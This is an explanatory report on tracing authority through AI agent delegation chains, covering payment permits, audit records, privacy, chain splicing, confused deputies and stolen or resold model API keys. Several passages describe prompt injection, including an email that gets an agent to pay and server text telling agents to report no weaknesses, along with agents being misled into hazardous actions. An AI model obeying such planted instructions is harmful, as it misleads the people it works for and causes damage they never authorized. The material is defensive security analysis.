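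Some owners can't be reached. Old servers keep running after their operator has closed, and many internet-connected devices give no indication of who owns them. Researchers who measure how many machines have a particular flaw may contact millions of addresses, and they can't collect a signature for each. Requiring one for every scan would end such research, while intruders could continue with scanners that work without a permit.

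A reasonable compromise would make the requirement depend on the possible harm, as Reece suggests for proof of identity between companies. A scanning service could list a server's public services without a permit but would need one before trying passwords or testing whether a flaw could be exploited.

### Checking authority at the moment of action

A permit can be out of date by the time an agent uses it. Alice may have changed jobs since she signed, or other agents may have used up the allowance. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that checks for such changes immediately before an action takes effect. All five authors are executives at ChainIT, the company whose platform the protocol uses.

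The protocol is for payments started by a person or an agent. It computes a digest of the exact transaction, including the payer, the recipient, the amount and the period in which it is valid. Ten conditions must then hold at once, including that the agent has authority under the organisation's current records, that the information about withdrawn permissions is recent, and that any required human approval is in place. If they do, the agent gets a credential that works once, for that transaction only. Changing the recipient's account would change the digest, so the payment system would refuse the credential.

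One condition for issuing a credential is that the system has reserved capacity under any shared limit. If Alice's two subagents both asked for the last of their 500 requests, the system would reserve it for one and refuse the other. As with any shared count, requests made through a company outside the system would not count toward the limit.

The agent acts without a human as long as it stays within its limits. A person with separate authority must approve the exact transaction if it involves a new recipient, a larger sum or an irreversible payment. The equivalent in Alice's test would be a request to add a fourth server.

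The record of an agent's authority includes a permitted purpose, along with permitted recipients and amounts. But none of the ten conditions tests the purpose separately, so a firm would have to express it as limits or rules before the system could enforce it.

Payments suit this design because each has a few fixed details and a clear moment when the money moves. A security test can involve thousands of requests, and each may depend on the response to the one before. Issuing a new credential for every request would be slow, while using one credential for the whole morning would bring back the problem of outdated authority. It is probably most practical to issue one credential for each order to the scanning tool, such as an order to list the services on `web-1` with at most 100 requests. The tool could check the owner's permit and reserve all 100 requests before sending the first.

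## Who can reconstruct the chain afterwards, and at what cost to privacy?

Even after all these checks, somebody may have to find out why traffic from Alice's test reached the payroll database. The evidence is spread across several companies' logs, which may have nothing in common. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a shared way to write and connect such records. In one example, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the traveller needs to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

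### One scan in four records

In this architecture each party records its own behaviour, so no central observer has to watch the whole job. An "audit context" connects the records. It travels with every call, either in the message headers or inside the access token. The subagent's call to the scanning tool could include this one, with invented contents:

```json
"audit": {
  "trace_id": "test-0412",
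  "parent_id": "act-003",
  "delegation_chain": ["alice", "planner", "subagent-7"]
}
```

The `trace_id` stays the same for the whole job, and the `parent_id` points to the record of the event just before. MCP's `traceparent` entry works in a similar way but has no room for identities or permissions. The full trail for one scan could look like this:

| Record | Who writes it | Parent | Contents |
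| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| `int-001`, interaction, 10:00 | The software that takes Alice's request | None | "Test our three web servers. Change no data." |
| `del-002`, delegation, 10:01 | The planner | `int-001` | `subagent-7` may scan `web-1` until 10:30, with at most 100 requests |
| `act-003`, action, 10:02 | The subagent | `del-002` | Asked the scanning tool to list the services on `web-1` |
| `svc-004`, service, 10:02 | The scanning company | `act-003` | Received this order from `subagent-7` and sent 84 requests to `web-1` |

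Suppose a later scan touches the payroll database. An investigator starts with the scanning company's record and follows the parents back. If the subagent recorded a scan of `web-1` but the scanning company recorded an order for the database, one of the records is wrong. If both list the database, the investigator checks the delegation record. If it limited the subagent to `web-1`, the subagent exceeded its instructions. If the limit included the database, the planner may be at fault, and the interaction record shows whether Alice had put the database out of bounds.

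Kühlewind and Birkholz add a record for every change in permission, such as an approval, a narrowing or a withdrawal. Read in order, these records show what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. If the firm withdrew the planner's delegation at 10:10, the records would help settle whether a scan at 10:12 broke the rules. The investigator would also need to know when the scanning company learned of the withdrawal, because the company may have relied on a list that was a few minutes old.

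The September version of the draft is unclear about who writes the action record. In the overview, the agent writes it, but later passages place the record where the action takes effect, which is usually at the service. The difference affects how far an investigator can rely on the record, because the subagent can only give its own account of its call, while the scanning company can record the call as it arrived, "not as reported by the Agent".

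### What attestation and a transparency log add

A signature on a record shows which key signed it. Attestation adds evidence of which software was running on the computer that produced the record, and how it was configured. In RATS, the IETF's attestation framework, the machine produces signed measurements of its software, and a separate verifier compares them with the expected values. This comparison would detect a replaced planner program, but not a false instruction given to the genuine one.

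A transparency log is a register that lets people add entries but not remove them. The IETF's design for such logs is called SCITT. An auditing service signs a record and submits it to the log, which returns a receipt tying the record to a position in the register. These logs usually combine the digests of all entries into a single digest. Changing an old entry would alter the combined digest, and anyone who had kept the earlier value would notice.

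Once the log has issued a receipt for `del-002`, the planner's operator can't replace that record with a stricter version that puts the blame on the subagent. The log's operator also can't show one history to Alice's firm and a different one to the scanning company without risking discovery. Because the log or the verifier might be compromised, Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend using several and comparing the results.

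Both mechanisms are optional, and neither guarantees that a record's contents are true. The planner could register a false delegation record at 10:01 and still get a valid receipt for it. A log will also lack any record that nobody submitted, though the gap may be visible. If the scanning company's record points to `act-003` and nobody can produce it, the investigator knows that a record is missing and whom to ask.

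### When the intruder keeps the records

Kühlewind and Birkholz designed the system to reconstruct the chain afterwards, and they treat using it to block actions as out of scope. In Lampson's terms, it can make punishment more likely but doesn't act as a lock.

Its value therefore depends on who keeps the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz want an auditing service that is independent of the agent, but they also describe a simpler arrangement in which each agent runs its own store and sends copies to the agents it deals with. This needs no separate connection, but it requires more trust in the company behind each agent. *EP Architecture* (2026), another proposal for auditing agents across organisations, similarly warns that a log the operator controls may help to run a system but isn't, on its own, evidence that outsiders can use against a dishonest operator. According to the same proposal, ordinary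 logs are enough inside one trusted organisation.

An intruder who runs the orchestrator is the extreme case of a dishonest operator. He writes the interaction record, so he can invent both Alice and her purpose. He also writes the delegation records and the action records of every subagent he starts. He can give each of ten subtasks its own `trace_id` so that they look like ten unrelated jobs. Attestation would correctly confirm that his own program ran unmodified, and a transparency log would permanently preserve his false records. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the architecture doesn't solve collusion across all roles or a service's refusal to record what happened.

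Independent evidence has to come from parties that the intruder doesn't control. The language model provider receives the text of each subtask and the account that sent it, whatever `trace_id` the planner chose. The architecture has no separate role for this provider, although it could count as one of the external services. The scanning company knows its customer, the time and the target. The owner of the attacked server has the traffic. Without a common identifier, investigators have to match these records by account, time and address, much as they do now. If the intruder runs an open-weight model on his own machines, there are no model provider records to match.

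The architecture helps more when an intruder takes over a planner that Alice's firm already runs. By then the firm's auditing service has registered the earlier records, and he can't rewrite them. His later records may also conflict with those of the services he calls.

Honest companies also leave gaps. When Kühlewind and Birkholz announced their proposal, Kieran Sweeney, an engineer at cred.ninja, asked for guidance on chains in which one hop uses cookies, API keys or a company's own session tokens. The hosting company is at the end of such a hop. It receives only the scanning company's API key, so investigators can connect its records to Alice only if the scanning company supplies the link.

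### The AUDIT session at the IETF

These records are useful across companies only if the companies write them the same way, so Kühlewind and Birkholz took the idea to the IETF. On 22 May 2026 they requested a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF uses to first discuss a topic. Pam Dingle of Microsoft joined the request. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) wrote that the aim was to form a working group and expected about 100 people to attend.

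The proposed charter that Mirja and Henk circulated listed four products: an architecture, formats for the records, extensions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, and advice on deployment. The group would not write auditing policies or compliance rules. A standard written under this charter could define how the scanning company writes a service record, but a law or a contract would have to oblige the company to keep one.

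Kühlewind's request listed six existing groups whose technology overlapped with the plan, including those for OAuth, WIMSE, SCITT and RATS. The IETF declined it on 6 July. The IETF's public history of the request includes no reason, so it isn't clear whether the overlap was the cause.

The session went ahead four months later at IETF 127, in San Francisco in November. According to the IETF's agenda, Kühlewind had ten minutes to present the architecture, including privacy and the difference between logging and auditing. Jonathan Rosenberg, who co-wrote one of the two AAuth proposals, presented the needs of end users. Other speakers covered cloud services in large firms and the auditing of audio and text. The chairs barred presentations of particular solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter.

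No decision to form a working group appears to be public as of early December 2026. The architecture is still an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted, and the draft labels the field names in its sample records as placeholders.

### What the records reveal

Shortly after the meeting, Flanagan (2026) argued for caution in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* She accepts that identifying agents can help settle who is liable when one overspends or leaks a secret, but objects that it could expose the people behind the agents. Websites and data brokers already track what people do online, and a reliable link between a person's agents would let them track much more. An agent's requests can also reveal what the person wants, what constraints they have, and which decisions they are willing to hand over.

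Her example is another flight. An airline may know that somebody looked at its website, but with a full record of intent it could also learn that the traveller has a certain medical condition, can't pay more than a certain sum, and is going to a job interview that their employer mustn't find out about. Nobody in the transaction needs all of this. The airline could use some of it against the traveller, since knowing the highest price they would accept gives it less reason to offer a lower one. Declared limits in general have this problem, because a service must know a limit to enforce it.

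Kühlewind and Birkholz concede much of this. A shared `trace_id` reveals that a larger job exists and roughly how big it is, the list of actors identifies everyone who took part earlier, and the parent links show how the job was organised. They note that companies already use similar tracing data to profile accounts, and that attackers use it for reconnaissance. In Alice's case, the scanning company could learn which departments of her firm run agents and how often they test their servers. A thief who broke into an audit store serving many firms could see which servers each firm had worried about, and perhaps what the tests had found.

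A common identifier would let two scanning companies discover that their harmless-looking orders belong to one intrusion, but it would also let a pharmacy and a recruiter discover that they have the same customer.

### Hiding part of the record

One of the simpler remedies is a transparency log that stores only a digest of a conversation while the firm keeps the text, so readers of the log can't see what Alice wrote. The investigator then depends on the firm to produce the text. If the firm deletes it, the investigator can use the digest to prove that a conversation existed, but not what was in it. Readers of the log can also still see that something happened at a certain time.

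Partial disclosure, as in the profiles of Prasad and colleagues, keeps names from the service. Flanagan points out that a service can often establish that an agent has permission without learning who gave it. For example, the scanning tool needs proof that the owner of `web-1` agreed to a scan, but it doesn't need Alice's name. If the scan causes damage, though, the scanning company has to ask the token's issuer who was responsible. This works as long as the issuer is honest and still in business.

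A stronger measure is to give each service a different identifier for the same job. One way is to compute it with the HMAC function that macaroons use:

idₛ = HMAC(K, job, s)

Here s is the name of the service and K is a secret key that Alice's firm keeps. The first scanning company always receives the same identifier for this job, so it can still count requests against a limit. The second company receives a different one, and the two can't match their records without K. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest such identifiers for cases where nobody needs to connect the services. Somebody does need to connect them when an attack is split across several companies, and this measure removes the link that would have exposed the attack.

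The firm could also replace the whole internal chain with a random identifier whenever a call leaves its network, and keep a list matching each identifier to its chain. The scanning company would then learn nothing about the planner or the subagents. After an incident, it would ask the firm to look up the identifier. An honest firm can answer in minutes, but an intruder who runs the planner also holds the list and can delete it.

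### Who should be able to open a pseudonym?

Someone other than the originating firm could instead hold the missing link. Kühlewind and Birkholz mention encrypting the chain identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. The services would store only the encrypted identifier. The encryption has to give a different result each time, or the encrypted text would itself serve as a common identifier. The auditor could agree to decrypt identifiers only under set conditions, such as a court order or a server owner's report of a break-in.

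This keeps most of the traceability after an attack, provided that the identifiers were genuine. When the owner of a customer database reports a theft, the auditor can decrypt the identifiers from the services involved and find the other subtasks of the same job. An intruder who gave every subtask a new `trace_id` would defeat this, so the identifier should come from a party the intruder doesn't control. The model provider is a reasonable candidate, because it already has the prompts and would learn little more. It could derive the identifier from the account, although an intruder with several accounts would still get several identifiers.

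The arrangement does much less to stop an attack in progress. The auditor opens an identifier when somebody is suspicious, and attackers split an attack across services so that no single service has reason to suspect anything. To catch the pattern early, the auditor would have to decrypt and compare everyone's tasks all the time, including the medical searches and the job interviews. That would give one organisation the record that Flanagan fears. A narrower version could limit routine comparison to services such as vulnerability scanners, where the customers are mostly firms and the possible harm is large.

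The auditor also has to keep its keys, and the services have to keep their records, long enough for an investigation. A victim may discover an intrusion months after it happened, and if the services delete their records after 30 days, nothing will be left to decrypt. But the longer the data is stored, the more of it thieves could steal or governments could demand. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave the retention periods to future guidance on deployment.

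## How can a chain be forged, or carry false context under valid signatures?

A valid signature on a delegation record shows whose key signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. Most ways of deceiving a relying party exploit this limitation.

Forged context is a record of identity, authority or purpose that the named party never made. Laundered context is a validly signed record that misleads because its statements are false or someone left out its true origin. Even when every record is genuine, an agent can mistakenly use its permission for someone who has no right to it.

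| Deception | Do the signatures pass? | What is wrong |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Altered token | No | The issuer never signed these contents |
| Spliced chain | Yes | A listed handover never took place |
| Confused deputy | Yes | An honest agent uses its authority for the wrong party |
| False purpose | Yes | The principal signed a reason that isn't the real one |
| Restarted chain | Yes | The earlier hops are missing |
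| Hardened claim | Yes | An agent passed on an unchecked statement as a fact |
| Dishonest root | Yes | The principal is the intruder |

### Altered tokens and swapped keys

Signatures are very good at exposing altered tokens. Besides the 600 attacks described earlier, Prakash tried 100 times to widen a token's scope by adding tools, raising the budget or extending the expiry time. Both his programs rejected every attempt.

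An intruder therefore has more to gain from getting a false record properly signed, for example by replacing the agent's public key with their own. In AIP, a long-lived agent's public keys are in a document on its firm's website, so someone who takes over the website can publish different ones. The agent signs the document, and Prakash argues that a forgery would fail the signature check. This holds for a verifier that remembers the agent's old key, but a company that had never dealt with the agent would check the forgery against the intruder's key, and it would pass. AIP offers no defence if the intruder steals the agent's real private key.

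### Chain splicing

In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya reported a subtler forgery to the IETF's OAuth working group in *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*. It can occur when an authorization server receives one token about the user and another about the acting agent. The server validates each token, but the standard doesn't require it to check that the two belong to the same job. An intruder who controls one agent can therefore combine its user's token with the credential of an agent from someone else's job. An uncompromised server may find both valid and sign a new token recording a handover that never happened.

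In one of Chhaya's examples, set in a hospital, an oncologist's notes agent passes work to an agent that fetches lab results, and a radiologist's imaging agent passes work to a report generator. A spliced token could show the oncologist's notes agent handing work to the report generator, which might then be able to open cancer patients' records. Every name in the chain belongs to a real doctor or a registered agent, and the server's signature is valid.

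The standard treats earlier actors as informational and bars services from using them in access decisions. Chhaya expected this objection and answers that firms still use earlier actors in audits, where a false history can put the blame on the wrong agent. The splice can also affect access decisions, because the report generator is the current actor in the spliced token, and the standard lets services rely on the current actor. The main safeguard is the server's own policy on who may act for whom, which the standard leaves to each firm.

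Members of the working group disagreed about how much a standard should require. In Chhaya's discussion with the group (2026), Jeff Lombardo of AWS, a co-author of AIMS, argued that accepting a token exchange is a risk decision for each server. Agents choose their helpers as they go, so no server can know the whole path in advance. Lombardo wanted more security guidance and a separate draft for chains of actors, but no new requirements in the token exchange standard. Lombardo also rejected Chhaya's comparison with a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's login service, which came from unsigned tokens and a missing check on which customer they belonged to.

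Chhaya conceded that point and then asked only that the documents name the attacks. As far as Chhaya knew, no mainstream authorization server checked the integrity of delegation chains, "because nobody told them to look." These were individual members' views, not a decision of the working group.

If Alice's token is addressed to the planner, the server can block the basic splice simply by refusing any exchange in which a different agent is the actor. But an intruder who controls the planner could first request a token addressed to the agent he wants to add. The server then has to decide whether the planner may pass Alice's work to that agent, which it can't do by comparing names. This supports Lombardo's view that the server needs a policy. It also supports Chhaya's view, since a firm that has never heard of the attack is unlikely to write one.

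### Who has to sign a hop?

Signing each hop helps, but how much depends on who signs. In *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance*, McGuinness (2026) proposes that the authorization server sign a receipt for each agent it adds to the chain. Each receipt contains a digest of the one before. When a task passes through several companies' servers, a later server can't invent, reorder or selectively remove an earlier server's receipts.

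But if an intruder tricks a server into accepting a splice, the server will also sign a receipt for the false handover. The July version, *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), lists a compromised agent among the threats it doesn't stop, because a receipt records what a server asserted, not what an agent agreed to.

The step proofs of Prasad and colleagues come closer to fixing this, because the agents sign them. The report generator would have to sign a proof for the oncologist's job, and an intruder with only a copy of its token couldn't do that. Prasad and colleagues also require the server to confirm that the incoming token was meant for the agent exchanging it. The recipient of a task can optionally sign an acknowledgment that it accepted the hop.

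These repairs leave several risks. An intruder who controls both agents can make both sign. An agent can collude with its own authorization server, and a dishonest server can wrap genuine old receipts in a new token. If a second company replaces Alice's name with a customer number, the older receipts no longer have to name the same person as the token, so someone who controls an earlier server could insert receipts about somebody else. *OAuth Actor Receipts* recommends using one name throughout or agreeing on a trusted way to match the names.

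### The confused deputy

Instead of creating a false record, an intruder can get an honest agent to misuse a genuine one. Norm Hardy described this problem in 1988 and called it the confused deputy. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) summarises it as a component with few privileges causing a more privileged one to misuse its legitimate authority.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. An agent that opens a resource for a user is a confused deputy when:

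(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R

For example, suppose an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the HR database, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work. If the agent answers, it uses its own permission on behalf of someone who lacks it. The remedy is to check the user's permission as well as the agent's, which is also one of Reece's requirements for work between companies. A service can do this only if the call identifies the user, which a shared key doesn't do.

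Checking the user's permissions doesn't help when a stranger misleads an agent working for an authorized user. Agents read emails, web pages and documents, and a language model may follow instructions it finds there. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the result as an authorized agent being put to an unintended use.

Surapani and colleagues trace such a case through a chain:

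1. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. One of the emails contains text that requests a payment.
3. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance subagent, but not the limit that this task was read-only.
4. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays.

The tool can establish which agent called it. It can't discover that a stranger's email prompted the call, because no token mentions the email.

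Attenuating the finance subagent's token to read-only access would have prevented this payment, because the tool would have rejected it. But if the user had asked the orchestrator to pay the invoices, the injected text could have changed the recipient without exceeding the token's scope.

Zhou and Zhang therefore distinguish information that may influence a decision from information that may authorize one. A document can supply facts for a report but can't authorize sending the report to someone new. One system in their survey, ToolFence, checks where the sensitive values in a tool call came from, so a firm could use it to block payments to account numbers that appear only in an email. Invoices normally include the account to pay, though, so the firm would also need a list of its suppliers' approved accounts.

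A version of this problem can arise in Alice's test without any extra permission. Her subagent reads whatever `web-1` returns. An intruder who had already broken into that server could leave instructions there for AI agents to report no weaknesses. A subagent that obeyed would stay within its limits of 100 requests and 30 minutes, and its false report would carry a valid signature. Alice might discover the deception by repeating the scan with ordinary software that doesn't interpret text.

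All of Prakash's attacks targeted the token, so they can't show how agents respond to such text. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* uses an experiment better suited to that question. Four agents (a Supervisor, a Researcher, a Validator and an Executor) work with signed tokens tied to their task. A separate component determines what the policy allows, and a sandbox records the actual changes to a database and to files. This setup can measure separately whether an attack took over the agent it reached and whether it had any real effect. An experiment that counted only real effects could rate a pipeline as safe even when its agents follow an attacker's instructions and only a narrowly scoped token at the last step prevents damage.

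### A real signature on a false purpose

A principal can also sign a reason she knows is false, as Alice would if she planned to sell the list of weaknesses. After an incident, her signature would at least stop her from denying that she gave this reason. A permit from the server's owner would confirm her right to run the test, but not her plans for the results.

Even if Alice is honest, someone else may supply the false context. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes an insider threat that requires only a configuration change, which whoever assembles an agent's context can already make. At Alice's firm, that person could add a line to the planner's standing instructions saying that all security tests include the payroll database. The planner would then pass on a false limit in good faith and sign the handover. *Permitted but Unauthorized* argues for enforcing limits below the model,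 where its instructions can't change them, and provides a detector that firms can run on their own logs. A token that covered only the three web servers would stop the payroll database scan regardless of the planner's instructions.

### A chain that starts again in the middle

The scanning company accidentally cut the delegation chain by using one API key for all its customers. An intruder could do this deliberately by setting up a relay that accepts his tasks and starts a new chain in its own name for each one. The new record would correctly show that the relay requested the task, but it would omit the intruder.

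Receipts don't expose the cut. A server can't remove the oldest receipt from an existing chain, because the next receipt contains its digest. But *OAuth Actor Receipts* lets a server start a new chain so that adoption can be gradual, which leaves the oldest hops without receipts. These often include the handover from the person to the first agent, which matters most to an investigator. A server can also mark its receipts as complete, but the mark covers only the agents visible in the token, so it can be accurate even when the token lists nobody before the relay.

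Honest companies also drop earlier hops, to protect their customers' privacy or because their systems use different names for the same person. Chhaya points out that under plain token exchange, nobody can tell a legitimate deletion from a splice. Chhaya suggests replacing each deleted hop with a signed statement of the removal. The hosting company would then at least know that the chain had an earlier part and whom to ask about it.

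The intruder's relay would leave out this statement too. The most reliable defence is for a service to accept a chain that begins with an intermediary only if a contract obliges that intermediary to record which incoming task led to which outgoing call. The service still has to trust the intermediary to keep honest records.

### When a claim becomes a fact

Agents pass on conclusions as well as tasks, usually as short summaries. Suppose a file on `web-1` contains the sentence "The security team has approved login tests." The subagent reports that, according to a file on the server, the team has approved login tests. The planner then tells a second subagent that login tests are approved, without mentioning the source. Both agents could sign their messages, and both signatures would be valid. The second subagent now has what looks like the planner's own confirmation, although nobody checked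 the file's claim.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* cites a paper whose title calls this "verification-status laundering". The framing a planner passes down can considerably change an agent's behaviour. Ying and colleagues found that GPT-5 carried out hazardous tasks far more often as a subordinate.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) studies misleading claims of authorization between agents. Its experiments use synthetic task records and simulated approvers, and a program defines what each approver has authorized, regardless of what the agents tell each other. The paper recommends that systems independently verify any claim that depends on the current state of affairs and explicitly check authorization before each protected action.

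For the login tests, this means looking up the approval in the firm's records before the first attempt. The defence works well for approvals because a record should exist. It is less useful for a subagent's judgement, such as a claim that a server can handle a heavy scan. For those claims, the planner can keep the source attached, so the next agent at least has a record that the claim is one subagent's opinion.

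### Why one "verified" label isn't enough

Laundering is easier when a system reduces several checks to one label. If the scanning company's software marks a request as "verified", an employee may assume that someone has checked the agent, the person and the permission, even though the software has checked only a key. *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026) sets out 13 classes of claims that designers should keep apart. Alice's test shows why for four of them.

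| Claim | What a successful check establishes | What it leaves open |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Live agent | `subagent-7` holds its key now | Whether anyone authorized the scan |
| Human authority | Alice approved the test beforehand | Which program is calling |
| Delegated scope | The token covers a scan of `web-1` | Whether the right agent is presenting it |
| Evidence of the action | A log contains 84 requests to `web-1` | Whether anyone permitted them, and whether the log is complete |

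Different parties also do the checks, and the results go out of date in different ways. The scanning company can test the subagent's key on every connection, but Alice's approval is in her firm's records, and she may have withdrawn it five minutes ago. A single label can't show that one check succeeded and the other is out of date.

Bu recommends that designers specify, for each claim, what carries it, who verifies it, how recent it must be and what happens if the check fails. They should also state exactly what an application may conclude if the check passes. After checking the subagent's key, for example, the software could report that this connection holds the registered key, but not that the scan is authorized.

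The draft includes tests that a careful system should pass. A system fails if it treats an agent's report on its own work as independent confirmation, or a log entry that names Alice as proof that she approved the action. It also fails if it accepts an approval signed after an action as one given beforehand. Suppose a scan reaches the payroll database at 10:12 and a manager signs an approval at 10:40. The signature is genuine, but the scan had no approval when it ran. Bu would require independent evidence that the approval came first, and a time written beside the signature isn't enough.

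Another test covers agents that use a saved password to bypass their chain. A relying party can claim that a narrow token governed an agent's action only if it has ruled out or accounted for every other way the agent could have gained access.

Bu's draft is a guide for reviewing protocols and doesn't define a token or protocol, so it can't supply a missing check. It can keep reviewers from accepting a different, successful check in its place.

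### When the root is dishonest

Suppose the person at the root of the chain is the intruder. He opens an account, starts his own planner and declares that the task is a security test of someone else's server. The true chain already leads from his account to the scanning tool, so he doesn't need to splice anything. His agents act for the principal named in their tokens, so they aren't confused deputies. Each hop narrows the authority it received, every agent signs its own step, and the receipts cover the whole chain.

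The scanning company could refuse tokens from an authorization server it doesn't know. *OAuth Actor Receipts* requires this for receipts, because a valid signature alone is no reason to trust the signer. But an intruder with an account at an identity provider the company already trusts would pass that check.

In his chain, he falsely states that he may test the server and that he wants to protect it. Cryptography can tie both statements to his key, but it can't verify them, because the relevant facts lie outside anything he signs. The scanning company could check the first statement by asking for a permit signed by the server's owner. His aim may show only in what his agents do, and the records he keeps himself won't help reveal it.

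The chain still connects his subtasks to one account if he uses only one. The chain's value to an investigator then depends on what the company that issued the account knows about the person who opened it.

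## What if the account that starts the chain is stolen, resold or falsely registered?

Every hop in a delegation chain traces back to the root, so a wrong name at the root makes the whole record misleading. The dishonest principal in the last section used his own account, so the chain led to him. But an operator can also use an account registered to someone else or to a person who doesn't exist.

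Alice's test depends on two accounts. Her login at the firm's authorization server starts the signed chain that the scanning tool checks. The planner's language model runs on the firm's account with a model provider, and the provider's records begin with that account. A thief who copies the firm's API key for the model can run his own agents at the firm's expense, but he can't get a token that names Alice without her password or the session credential that keeps her logged in.

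| How the operator got access | Whom the record names | Where an investigator would have to look next |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Opened an account himself | The operator | The account's own details |
| Registered with false documents | An invented person, or the real owner of the documents | Payments and network addresses |
| Stole a key or session | The victim | The victim's systems, to find out how it leaked |
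| Bought access from a reseller | The owner of whichever account the reseller used | The reseller's customer list, if it keeps one |

These routes overlap, because resellers buy stolen keys and register accounts under false names.

### Attacks on other people's keys

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several operators who ran Claude on stolen access. Anthropic labels them Generative Threat Groups (GTGs). GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking, politically motivated hacker who attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026.

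The hacktivist searched public containers, which are packages of ready-to-run software, for API keys that developers had left inside by mistake. A program tested the keys and rotated the agents' requests among those that worked. The owners were still using the keys, so the hacktivist's traffic blended in with theirs. The campaign ran entirely on stolen keys for about a month. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had got inside at least 14.

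This operator also used subagents for reconnaissance and code review. Even a perfect record tracing each subagent back to its model account would have led to a firm whose only fault was a leaked key. By switching between leaked keys, the operator could also have spread the subtasks over several victims' accounts, so they would not have traced back to a single account, which might have exposed the pattern.

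GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money for it. During several break-ins they found the victims' AI keys and switched their own work to them. They used one key for roughly three weeks while they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued work on an online shop for stolen payment cards. Anyone tracing the retail attack through the provider's records would have arrived at the key's owner, an earlier victim.

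One affiliate had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), which studied keys from 14 service providers, found that websites also leak keys, and more often than earlier research suggested. Most of the leaked keys were added when software assembled the finished site, so a developer who checked only the original code would miss them.

Another affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from a software company's stored sessions. The tokens belonged to over 40 of the company's corporate customers and were issued by Microsoft's cloud identity service. They are closer to Alice's login than to an API key, because a thief with a working session may be able to act in an employee's name.

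### Loot, compute and cover

According to Anthropic, someone who steals AI credentials can sell them, use them to run agents at the owner's expense, and disguise that activity as the owner's in the provider's records.

Cover is the most serious of these for a delegation chain. If a thief copies Alice's session, uses it to start the planner and orders a damaging scan, every signature is valid and the record leads to Alice.

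This record is more precise than one from the old shared key, but in this case it is wrong. Investigators therefore have to treat the name at the root as the account's owner and find out separately whether the owner was also the operator.

GTG-50020, a financially motivated Russian-speaking group or individual, targeted AI companies for their credentials. The actor planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated test environment that caused it to reveal the production keys it held for several model providers. The actor then switched to those keys and continued attacking the vendor and unrelated targets. A follow-on campaign tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to gain that access failed.

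### How resellers pool accounts

Stolen access is easy to sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) explains that people buy from unofficial sellers because providers limit access by region, charge prices that can be too high for students and independent researchers, and prohibit the resale of keys. Many customers are therefore ordinary developers who aren't trying to hide an attack.

In August 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, described "transfer stations", the trade's name for services that resell access to AI models. A customer buys credits anonymously, often through a Chinese-language marketplace, and sends prompts to the station. The station's software picks a working credential from a pool, forwards the prompt to the real provider, returns the answer and deducts the credits. The provider's records identify only the credential's owner.

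The pool needs a constant supply of cheap credentials, and Unit 42 found that many stations use stolen ones. In some cases, attackers added an exposed credential to a station within minutes, and the owners' bills reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped the traffic. Many providers make this easier by setting no limit on use and sending the bill only at the end of a cycle.

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), from Pillar Security, traces one such business from the search for victims to the sale. The researchers' honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers do, captured 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Bots looked for unprotected AI servers, a second set of machines tested what they found, and a site called silver.inc sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60% below the usual price. The 35,000 sessions don't measure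 the size of that business, because by late January a separate campaign aimed at MCP servers produced 60% of the traffic. Cohen and Fogel traced silver.inc only as far as an alias, "Hecker".

GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap Claude access but passed its customers' prompts to a different model. It also installed a program that copied their Anthropic credentials, then sold those credentials to other resellers. In a similar scheme that Anthropic describes, the program stayed on the victim's device and sent the thief the new session when the victim reset a compromised account.

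Resellers also fill their pools with accounts registered under invented identities, using fake or stolen payment cards. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward requests to Claude from customers who thought Kimi was answering. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Split equally, that would be about 56 requests per account, which would hardly stand out from normal use.

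### What a relay does to the record

Not every reseller uses stolen accounts, but any relay between a customer and a model provider prevents the provider from identifying the customer and the customer from knowing what the provider received. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that encryption doesn't prevent this, because the relay decrypts each request before forwarding it over a second connection. The relay can read the request, change it or send it to a different model.

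They tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and compared the answers with those from the official services. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave detectably different answers for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and a different answer doesn't prove that the relay swapped the model.

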